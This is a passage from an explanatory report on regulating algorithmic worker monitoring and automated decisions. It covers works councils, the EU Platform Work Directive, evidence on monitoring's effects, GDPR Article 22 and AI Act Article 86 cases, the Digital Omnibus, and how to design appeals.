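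With this power, a council can bargain over details that no statute would contain. It might accept the use of live data to move workers between aisles, but insist that managers see only team averages and never issue a warning based on a scanner log alone. *Negotiating Limits on Algorithmic Management in Digitalised Services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) examines call centres in Germany and Norway where worker representatives had secured limits on how managers used monitoring data.

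Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a works council, but those that do tend to be large and employ around two-fifths of the workforce. A council's agreement also cannot make disproportionate monitoring lawful. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a works agreement must itself meet the GDPR's standards, including necessity, and that judges can check whether it does. The case began when a German company moved its staff's data into Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, and sent more than the works agreement allowed.

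New South Wales treats worker monitoring as a safety issue. Employers there already had to give 14 days' written notice of surveillance. A 2026 law extends their duty of care to "digital work systems", which include algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. An employer that allocates work through such a system must consider whether it leads to unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or surveillance, or to discrimination. Union officials who hold a safety entry permit and suspect a breach can require the employer to help them inspect the system.

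Business groups objected that letting unions inspect the software would expose trade secrets and other people's personal data. The risk is real, but union officials already have duties under their entry permits and can lose the permits for breaching them. Inspection can also show how a system sets targets when notice does not. A picker can tell that the target has gone up, but only someone with access to the software can see whether it rises each time the team meets it. The union can inspect the system but cannot veto it.

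### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), combines notice, limits, human review and collective rights for people who find work through apps. About 43 million people in the EU find work this way, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

From the moment a person applies for work, a platform's automated systems may not process data about their emotional state or private conversations, collect any data while they are off duty, or use data to predict whether they will join a union. The platform must give workers a written description of the monitoring by their first working day, including the main factors behind automated decisions and how much each one counts. It must give their representatives a fuller description before it starts using the system.

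Under the GDPR, an organisation must seek people's views on its impact assessment only "where appropriate". The directive removes that qualification, so a platform must always ask its workers. It must also give the assessment to their representatives, and consult employees' representatives before introducing a monitoring system or substantially changing one. The representatives may bring an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions have affected people and involve the representatives in that evaluation.

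Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. Staff who oversee the system must have the authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for using that authority. Drivers had already won some of these protections under the GDPR by challenging individual dismissals in court.

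Platforms must also provide a channel through which workers can talk to one another and to their representatives, and may not monitor it. Without this channel, couriers who never share a workplace would struggle to elect representatives. Genuinely self-employed people get most of the data rights but not the right to consultation. The directive partly makes up for this by presuming that someone is an employee where the facts show direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise.

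Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*), although Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. In Germany, the upper house was still pressing the government for a draft bill in the autumn (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). A directive binds governments, and workers generally cannot enforce it against a private company until national law gives effect to it. A courier in Berlin therefore has much weaker rights this week than one in Tallinn. Unions also fear that some countries will weaken existing labour laws when they implement the directive (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*), although the directive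 forbids them to use it as a justification.

The directive does not help the warehouse picker, because it covers platforms that organise work at a customer's request and an ordinary warehouse with scanners is not such a platform. The European Parliament has asked the Commission to propose similar rules for all workplaces.

| Law | Before monitoring starts | When software contributes to discipline | Who can intervene |
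|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Inform workers and representatives | No duty under this article | Regulators |
| Connecticut's 1998 law | Give or post written notice | No duty | State labour officials |
| California's SB 947 | No notice | Human oversight, other evidence, notice afterwards | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors |
| German works council law | Reach agreement with the council | Whatever the agreement says | The council, before the system starts |
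| New South Wales' 2026 law | Assess risks to health and safety | No specific duty | Safety regulator; unions can inspect |
| Platform Work Directive | Inform, assess with workers, consult | Human decision, written reasons, review in two weeks | Regulators, courts, representatives in legal proceedings |

### What monitoring does to people and to output

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that electronic monitoring does not improve performance on average. *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Siegel, König and colleagues, 2022) combined 70 samples and found a correlation with performance of −0.01, which is effectively zero. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (0.11), slightly less job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more misbehaviour, such as slacking or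 breaking rules (0.09).

These effects are small. If an employer monitored half of a large workforce, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of monitored workers were above the median for stress, compared with 46% of the others. But the averages combine many kinds of monitoring, including laboratory tasks that end after an hour. They are weak evidence of how a scanner affects workers when it times them for years and can lead to their dismissal.

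*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people and found no gain in performance from monitoring. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, but every form of monitoring raised stress. Honest notice therefore seems to reduce workers' resentment but not their stress, which employers can probably reduce only by monitoring less.

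Surveys of workers report larger differences, but with weaker designs. In the American Psychological Association's 2023 survey of about 2,500 US workers, 56% of those who knew their employer monitored them said they typically felt tense or stressed at work, compared with 40% of the rest. The difference may arise because monitored jobs are worse in other ways. *Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023) surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in the United States, and 41% said they had been injured while working there. People in pain may have been more likely to respond, and the survey cannot separate the effect of monitoring from that of lifting boxes.

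Managers are more positive, but many have doubts. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Most thought the tools improved their own decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. Some 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a tool got something wrong, and 27% could not easily follow its reasoning. A manager who can't follow a score is unlikely to be able to explain a warning based on it to the worker.

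There is less evidence on consultation. An earlier OECD survey of finance and manufacturing workers in seven countries found that those whose employers consulted them about new technology were more likely to say AI had improved their performance and working conditions. Good employers may both consult more and treat workers better, so this does not show that consultation caused the difference.

*Contested Transparency* (Burdin, Dughera, Landini and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a causal test, using data on more than 21,000 European workplaces. Many countries grant employees a right to representation only above a certain number of staff, so workplaces just above the threshold should otherwise resemble those just below it. Workplaces with representation used digital monitoring more. One explanation is that workers accept monitoring more readily when somebody can stop managers from abusing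 it. This finding undermines both the fear and the hope that representatives will block monitoring, but it does not show whether the monitored workers were better off.

### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to monitor workers, most clearly to prevent theft. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions by waiters. Identifiable theft fell by about 22%. Revenue rose by about 7%, far more than the stolen money could explain, probably because waiters put more effort into selling. So monitoring can raise output in some settings even though it has no effect on average, and an employer with a specific problem has a better case for monitoring than one that collects data because it might prove useful.

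Telling workers about monitoring can sometimes defeat its purpose. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), a supermarket that was losing up to about €25,000 a month hid cameras over its tills for ten days. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this because the suspicion of theft was serious and the filming was brief. The exception does not cover permanent hidden filming.

Safety is a strong reason for monitoring in principle, but employers should check that monitoring improves it. When the United States made lorry drivers replace paper logs with electronic ones, drivers complied better with limits on driving hours. But *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) found no fall in accidents, and more unsafe driving, such as speeding, among small firms' drivers, who may have been trying to cover the same distance in fewer hours. Drivers could have predicted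 this if they had been consulted.

Employers also argue that a scanner is fairer than a supervisor with favourites. In 2023, a court in Hanover allowed Amazon to keep collecting performance data continuously at its Winsen warehouse, partly because the data gave managers an objective basis for feedback. Workers who suspect a manager of prejudice may well agree that the scanner is fairer. But when a blocked aisle delays a worker, the scanner records the worker as slow, and a manager who trusts the number has no reason to check why. The log is fairer if workers can see their own entries and add an explanation, and fairest if they can also use it against a manager who treats them worse than an equally fast colleague.

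Consultation can also be a burden on employers. A firm of 12 people has no personnel department, and even a large firm may spend months negotiating while its competitors move ahead. Small firms deserve simpler duties, and the directive accordingly makes only larger platforms pay for experts. Otherwise, much of the work is not extra, because employers are already expected under the GDPR to know what each indicator is for and how long they keep the data. Amazon's fine stood at €15 million because the company could not explain why it kept data for 31 days.

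### From proposal to review

The order matters because workers can change little once the employer has signed a contract with a supplier. National law may require more than these steps.

1. Write down the problem before choosing a product. "Too many parcels go to the wrong address" is a problem that workers can help to solve, perhaps with better labels. "We lack visibility of performance" is usually a supplier's phrase.
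2. Go to the union or council while dropping the idea is still possible. If there is neither, let the workers elect representatives by secret ballot, and include agency staff and the night shift. Give them the supplier's documents, paid time to read them and an expert.
3. List every indicator with its purpose, the people who will see it, how long the system keeps it and what can happen to a worker because of it. Delete any indicator with a blank in its row.
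4. Carry out the impact assessment with the representatives, covering injuries and stress as well as privacy. Record their objections in their own words, with the employer's answer to each.
5. Agree limits in writing, such as no discipline on the strength of a score alone. Say what will happen if the two sides cannot agree.
6. Give every worker a short notice before the system starts, in a language they read. It should state the target and how to dispute a record.
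7. Run a trial in which nobody can lose pay or receive a warning. If the software flags 40 slow weeks and 15 turn out to have causes such as a broken scanner or a blocked aisle, more than a third of the warnings would have been unjust.
8. Start with a named person who can overrule the system, and count how often they do. If they never do, they may not be checking.
9. Review the system with the representatives after six months and then at least every two years, looking at injuries, resignations, disputes and whether the original problem has shrunk. Switch it off if it hasn't. A supplier's update that adds an indicator sends the employer back to step 3.

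### Signs of token consultation

The dates are the easiest part of a consultation to check. If the employer ordered the monitoring system before first meeting with workers, the meeting was about a decision already made. Meeting two days after workers receive a 90-page document is not much better, because they have had little time to read it.

A reviewer can then compare the first proposal with the final system. Consultation sometimes changes nothing because the proposal was good, but the reviewer should still be able to find at least one objection that the employer considered and answered with reasons. Minutes that record only that managers "presented" the system and "took questions" don't show this.

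It also matters who was consulted. An employer may have picked the representatives itself, or invited only permanent day staff when most of the workers with scanners are temporary. A survey can also exclude objections if it asks workers what colour scanner they would like but not whether they want the ranking.

A final check on the consultation is to ask a few warehouse pickers what happens when they think the scanner is wrong. If they describe a procedure and can name someone who has used it successfully, the consultation probably achieved something. If they don't take the question seriously, the consultation minutes are worth rereading.

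## Challenging an automated decision under GDPR Article 22

A picker who thinks the scanner is wrong may have no works council to complain to, and a shopper has none. In the EU, both can look to Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right "not to be subject to" certain decisions that software makes without a human. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that it is a prohibition, so a deployer that makes such a decision outside the permitted exceptions breaks the law even if the person affected never complains.

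### Four conditions and three exceptions

Article 22 applies only if a case meets all of these conditions:

1. There is a decision. The Court of Justice reads the word broadly, so it covers acts as well as formal rulings. Shutting a driver out of an app is a decision, and so is keeping a gate closed.
2. The decision is solely automated. The EU's data protection authorities advised in 2017 that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result, and considers all the relevant data. A supervisor who signs whatever the software produces does not count.
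3. It concerns an identifiable person. The deployer does not need a name. A face template on a watchlist is enough, because it singles one person out, but a count of people waiting at a crossing is not.
4. It has a legal effect or a similarly significant one. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. For similar significance, the GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement. The authorities also consider how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes people. Being turned away from one shop once might not qualify, but a ban that every supermarket in town enforces probably would.

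A decision that meets all four conditions is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. The authorities interpret "necessary" strictly, so automation does not qualify if the deployer could achieve the same goal by effective, less intrusive means. A firm with tens of thousands of applicants for one job has a better case than most, because its staff could not read every application in time.

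When a deployer relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision. If the deployer relies on a law instead, that law must provide the safeguards.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which includes face templates used to identify people. A supermarket whose door locked automatically on a face match would need either the shopper's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, and few people on a watchlist would consent. Other parts of the GDPR may stop such a system first. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million over cameras that looked for people whom courts had banned from its shops. The chain had no valid ground for processing everyone else's faces, so the authority did not need Article 22.

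### When a score counts as the decision

Many organisations buy scores from other companies and make the final decision themselves. In the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, a lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight it gave to each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it had not made a decision, since only the lender could refuse a loan.

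The Court of Justice held that when the German credit agency SCHUFA calculates a credit score, the calculation is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected the argument that only the lender makes a decision, because applicants then could not have obtained an explanation from either company. The lender did not know how the score had been calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have been exempt from the rules on decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal of a loan almost every time.

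"Strongly" has no numerical threshold. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a poor score, the score appears to determine the outcome. If it refuses 40 of them after examining their income and savings, the score is probably one factor among several. Intermediate cases are harder to judge, and even a very high refusal rate may not mean the score was decisive, because the bank's staff might have reached the same decisions from the other evidence.

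In 2025 Austria's data protection authority applied the same reasoning to the credit agency KSV1870. An electricity supplier had automatically rejected a customer because of the agency's score, and the authority found that this was an unlawful automated decision. The customer had no contract with KSV1870.

SCHUFA could matter for face recognition too, because the security company that generates an alert is often separate from the shop that acts on it. If guards in an EU shop ejected nearly everyone the software flagged, a lawyer could argue that the alert was the decision and that the security company had to answer for it. The argument is untested, since the court ruled on credit scores and contracts, and it would fail if staff checked the alerts well. Staff in the New Zealand supermarket trial, for example, did not confirm every alert, which suggests they were not simply obeying the software.

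The ruling adds less in a warehouse, where the employer both produces the score and issues the warning, so it cannot blame another company. A picker only has to show that the manager's involvement was not meaningful.

### What an explanation has to contain

Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to their data, also lets those subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract settled much of what this phrase means. The operator had refused a customer after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which would not adequately explain the result.

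According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the deployer must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested telling the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

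Suppose software warns a warehouse picker for working too slowly. The picker handled 690 items in 7.5 hours, or 92 an hour, against a target of 100. A useful explanation would add that the software counted a 40-minute gap in aisle 14 as working time. Without the gap, the rate would have been about 101 an hour. The picker now knows what to dispute, and may know that a fallen pallet was blocking the aisle that morning. A page of formulas could have been just as accurate without being useful to the picker.

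Companies often refuse to explain an automated decision because they say the method is a trade secret. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Disclosure to a regulator or court resembles Lazar's suggestion that a shop could explain its face matching to the public's representatives. But under the ruling, the person has to file a complaint or lawsuit before anyone independent sees the information.

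In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give adequate reasons when people with good credit asked why its software had rejected their credit card applications. The authority reduced the fine because the company had cooperated. A deployer can therefore be fined for not adequately explaining a refusal, even if nobody shows that the refusal was wrong.

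### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought the fullest test of Article 22 in the workplace. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments on their claims, which the campaign group Worker Info Exchange had supported.

Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. The company said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. It also treated some routine operations of the Uber and Ola apps as automated decisions with significant effects, including assigning rides, setting fares and, at Ola, calculating the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

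Both companies argued that the drivers were abusing a privacy right to get data for their employment disputes. The court rejected this argument and held that business secrets did not justify leaving an automated dismissal unexplained.

The drivers mainly won the right to information, and then had to fight to get it. Later in 2023, another Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two of them the required explanation. The Platform Work Directive should spare later drivers some of this argument. Where governments have put it into national law, only a human may close an account.

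### The shop, the warehouse, the traffic lights and the data centre

| System | Is there a decision? | Solely automated? | About an identifiable person? | Significant effect? | Where it drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in a shop | Yes, to eject or ban someone | Not if staff really check the match | Yes | A lasting ban probably, one ejection perhaps | Usually at the human check |
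| Productivity score in a warehouse | Yes, to warn, dismiss or cut pay | Only if the manager merely follows the score | Yes | Dismissal or lost pay yes, a prompt to speed up probably not | Usually at the manager's signature |
| AI traffic controller | Perhaps, in each change of the lights | Yes | Usually not | Rarely, for one change | At identifiability, and usually at effect |
| Data centre with its own turbines | Yes, but by the company and the permitting board | No | No, the noise reaches the whole street | Often severe | At automation and identifiability |

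Small design changes can alter how Article 22 applies to a system. If the traffic controller read number plates and closed a road to a particular driver, it would be making a decision about an identifiable person. If the shop's doors locked on an alert, the shop would lose its defence that staff had checked the alert. A redesign could hardly bring the data centre within Article 22, although its turbines do more lasting harm than most of the decisions the article covers.

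Article 22 can apply to infrastructure. If software disconnects one household through a smart meter after predicting that the family will not pay, it makes a decision that seriously affects identifiable people, possibly with no human involved. Cutting power to a whole district is different because the software makes no decision about anyone in particular.

### What Article 22 leaves out

A deployer can avoid Article 22 by involving a person before the decision is made, and it then does not owe anyone the article's right to human intervention afterwards. This result is perverse if the person adds nothing. Suppose managers approve 396 of the 400 warnings that software recommends issuing to pickers in a year. The approval rate alone does not prove that the managers are rubber-stamping, because the software may usually be right. But if the log records that they approved the warnings eight seconds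 apart, without opening the pickers' explanations, it is hard to call their involvement meaningful.

A decision can be wrong even when a human is really involved in it. Sainsbury's says its staff, not the software, mistook Warren Rajah for someone else. The mistake would not have happened without an alert, and the effect on him was the same as if the software had made it, but a rule about solely automated decisions would not help him.

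Decisions about groups are also hard to challenge under individual rights. If software raises the target for all 200 pickers by 5%, everyone has to work faster, but nobody has been singled out. Even a successful individual challenge may correct only one decision. If a picker gets a warning cancelled because an aisle was blocked, that does not change how the software treats the next blocked aisle. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations bring complaints for people who ask them to, and countries may let them act without being asked. This helps people share the cost of a case, but the organisation still has to show that the deployer broke somebody's data rights.

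Some systems make many small decisions, none of them large enough to challenge alone. Imagine an app that offers a courier 60 jobs a day and pays ten cents less for each one than it pays a colleague. The difference comes to €6 a day, or €1,320 over 220 working days. The Amsterdam court's treatment of ride allocation and fares suggests that judges can consider the pattern instead of a single offer. Pedestrians at an AI-controlled crossing cannot make this argument, because the system does not identify them or record how long each has waited.

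The GDPR covers only the processing of personal data, so Jason Haley would have no claim under it for his sleepless nights in Southaven, even if it applied in Mississippi.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Human sign-off can take a decision outside the scope of Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by giving people a right to a clear explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

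The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when a human made the final decision, so it can help a shopper whom a guard banned after a face match, or a picker whom a manager dismissed based on a score. Once the high-risk rules apply, the Act will generally require two people to verify a face match before anyone acts on it. That should prevent some wrongful ejections, but it will also put more ejections outside Article 22, so shoppers will depend on Article 86 for an explanation.

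Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but no right to have the decision reviewed or changed. A deployer can therefore explain a bad decision clearly and leave it in place. The article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

The AI Act's right to an explanation excludes high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure, as does its duty to assess fundamental rights. One justification is that explaining how a power grid protects itself could help an attacker. That does not justify preventing a family whose power such a system cut off from learning even that software was involved. Giving the explanation confidentially to a regulator, as in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, would address most of the security concern.

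It is unclear whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet. The article is outside the chapter whose high-risk duties the EU postponed, so a claimant could argue that it has applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer could answer that no system of this kind is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a person who can use either law.

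### Britain's new rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, effective 5 February 2026. British organisations making significant automated decisions with ordinary personal data no longer need one of the three exceptions. They can rely on almost any lawful basis, including their legitimate interests. For example, a British warehouse could let software issue warnings on that basis, while a German warehouse would still need an exception.

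The British rules require the organisation to tell the person about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention if they ask for it and let them contest the result. These safeguards also apply to decisions that a law authorises, whereas the EU's version leaves the safeguards for those decisions to the authorising law. The British rules define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. A minister can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

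Face recognition remains under tighter control. An organisation that uses sensitive data to make a significant decision still needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or law. A British shop that uses face recognition therefore has the same reason as before to keep a guard involved in the decision.

| Rule | Must software decide alone? | What can the person get? | Who is left out? |
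|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | No such decision outside the exceptions; human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest | People whose case had real human involvement |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | An explanation | People affected by critical infrastructure, and anyone about whom nobody made a decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | People whose case had meaningful human involvement |

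The British approach generally allows automated decisions and relies on review to protect the people affected. This could serve them better than a prohibition that deployers avoid with token human sign-off, but only if the review works.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU is considering a more modest step in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR and other data laws through the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI Act amendments that postponed the high-risk rules. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording for Article 22. Under that wording, a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. This would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new wording would also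 let a decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

The first change, from "forbidden unless A, B or C" to "allowed only where A, B or C", does not alter which decisions are permitted. The wording could still influence judges, who usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more generously.

The change to necessity matters more. At present, an employer that wants software to dismiss pickers has to explain why a manager could not do it. Under the Commission's wording, having a manager available would no longer count against the employer, but the employer would still have to connect the automated decision to the employment contract. The change would make little difference to shoppers and pedestrians, because they usually have no contract for the deployer to invoke.

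National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the European Union, were less enthusiastic. Their first draft appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, an association of European digital rights groups. A later draft from May (Council of the European Union, 2026) again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its explanatory notes appear to keep the Commission's point about necessity. According to these notes, a deployer may automate a decision that a human could also make, and should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The notes are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the law.

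Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that ambassadors failed to agree on a revised text on 7 October 2026, then approved the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October. The 179-page mandate (document 14756/26) supersedes the May draft, so it is the text to quote for the governments' exact position on Article 22.

The European Parliament had not adopted a position on the Digital Omnibus proposal by late October, and talks with the Council cannot begin until it does. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, from the Parliament, lists the industry and civil liberties committees as jointly responsible. Rijo counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament and found no date for a vote. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

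### Changes that could matter more to non-users

Other parts of the Digital Omnibus would affect people who cannot use Article 22. The Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person. A company that counts and tracks passers-by without being able to name them might then argue that the GDPR does not apply to it. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* points out that people would have to prove that the data was personal before they could see it.

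White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes). Rijo instead describes the outcome as a "relative definition", meaning that whether data counts as personal depends on who holds it. The two descriptions could lead to different advice for a company with anonymous-looking camera footage.

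The Commission also wanted to let organisations refuse or charge for requests from people who abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Uber and Ola made much the same complaint about their drivers. The Council's May draft is narrower because it requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples include offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit and making a request meant to harm a court case. A company facing a lawsuit might try to interpret the second example too broadly.

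Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposed package weakens employees' data protection rights, according to *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026). The article also describes how Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights at work.

Other proposed changes look less threatening. The Commission would exempt some organisations from notifying people who already know the essentials, but the May draft gives a craftsman and his clients as the typical case and excludes employment. Another proposal would permit face checks that compare a person with their own stored template, if that person controls it. It would not cover a shop that compares everyone at the door with a watchlist.

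### Simplification or weaker protection

According to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission presented simplification as a way to support European competitiveness. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the whole package was pitched as saving €5 billion by 2029. For Article 22, the argument is legal certainty. A bank that approves small loans in seconds needs to know whether it may do so. Many borrowers would also rather have an instant answer than wait for an employee to enter the same numbers.

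If the law forbids automation whenever a human could do the job, deployers have a reason to employ someone just to sign off on the system's decisions. Applicants then wait longer and lose the right to a proper review, because their decision was not solely automated. Allowing the automated decision and requiring a good review would be more honest.

Some supporters of reform think the Council has given away too much. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains that the package has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Barczentewicz (2026) argues in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council's redraft gives more interpretive power to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. This is a fair warning about the May draft, which moves an important point about necessity into the explanatory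 notes.

EDRi objects that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention as a formality. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) likewise criticises the move away from a general ban. In Brussels, AK Europa represents Austria's Chamber of Labour, whose members include the people who would receive such decisions at work. EDRi also argues that a change this large needs a full legislative process and an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, and does not belong in a simplification package.

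The objection is strongest for workers. A borrower can sometimes try another bank, but a picker dismissed by software may lose several weeks' wages before anyone reviews the case. The simplification argument depends on prompt, independent review, but the Commission's wording would loosen the test for automation without adding new requirements for that review. Legislators could accept the argument for instant loans and still require a human to decide on dismissals, as they have already done for platform workers.

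For shoppers and others with no contract, the right of access deserves more attention than the wording of Article 22, because they usually need it to find out that there was an automated decision.

### Bringing a challenge

A person in the EU who suspects they have been subject to an automated decision can take the following steps. A deployer can use the same steps to check whether it could answer a challenge.

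1. Ask in writing for the data, for whether software made the decision, and for the logic it applied. The deployer normally has one month to reply, and can take two more if the request is complex.
2. If the deployer says that a human decided, ask what that person looked at and whether they could have reached a different result. The deployer has to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR, so "a member of our team reviewed your case" is a poor answer.
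3. Ask for human intervention and send the evidence that the software lacked, such as a supervisor's message about the blocked aisle.
4. Use the rights that do not depend on Article 22. A shopper can demand the correction of a watchlist entry that carries the wrong photograph, whoever or whatever made the mistake. A person can also object to processing that relies on the deployer's legitimate interests.
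5. Complain to the data protection authority, which is free, or go to court. A court can award compensation for damage that the person can prove. A union or a non-profit group may be able to help, and may know of other people with the same problem.

The third step depends heavily on who receives the evidence. Article 22 requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", so the reviewer may work for the same team that chose the software.

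## Designing an appeal that corrects mistakes

A reviewer from the team that chose the software has a reason to defend it. Someone independent would probably do better, but people may still not know that they can appeal, may never see the evidence against them, or may win only after losing a month's wages. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) drew together recommendations on such problems from research published between 2016 and 2021. Their framework covers a system's features, such as explanations and human review, and how developers plan, test and monitor the system. They offer it as a starting point for testing in real settings.

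### The parts of an appeal

Standing is the right to bring an appeal. A shop that heard complaints only from people on its watchlist would turn away anyone staff had mistaken for one of them, such as Warren Rajah, who Facewatch said was not in its database. The shop should hear anyone adversely affected by a decision, and anyone they choose to speak for them, such as a relative or an advice centre.

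People also need notice of the right to appeal, preferably in the same message as the decision. CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* describes Anthony, a driver whom Queensland wrongly fined for using a phone. He resented the prospect of going to court and did not know that the state's revenue office would review a fine by email. Lyons, Velloso and Miller's *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) cites Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about the removal of their posts. Many of the 230 who had appealed reported difficulties, such as finding no instructions or getting no answer.

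To argue against a decision, people need access to the record behind it. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. Each read a mock letter in which their city accused them of renting out their home illegally, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then saw an information sheet based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed.

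All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The sheet gave a weight for each factor, such as +3.87 for the street code, and one participant answered, "Don't give me these numbers." The accusation was imaginary, and people facing a real penalty might react differently. Still, a dated advertisement for the flat would give the owner something to dispute, which a street code does not.

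Many participants thought it unfair to have to prove their innocence, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. Some expected it to be especially hard to prove that they had never let the property at all. An innocent shopper has the same difficulty, so the deployer should have to show that its decision was right.

The reviewer needs the power to change the result, and Alfrink and colleagues add that the reviewer needs more information than the system supplied. Someone who sees only a picker's rate and the target will probably agree with the software. Participants in Yurrita's study generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted help from a third party who understood the law and the technology.

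Deadlines should bind the deployer as well as the person appealing. In Western Australia, authorities told motorists a review of a camera fine could take up to 20 business days, according to 4X4 Australia's *Heavy-handed AI seatbelt fines overturned in WA amid wave of appeals*. That is tolerable for drivers if they can withhold payment in the meantime, but not for a picker who has lost shifts. Penalties should therefore not take effect until the review is finished. An ejection can't be delayed that long, so someone has to check the match beforehand.

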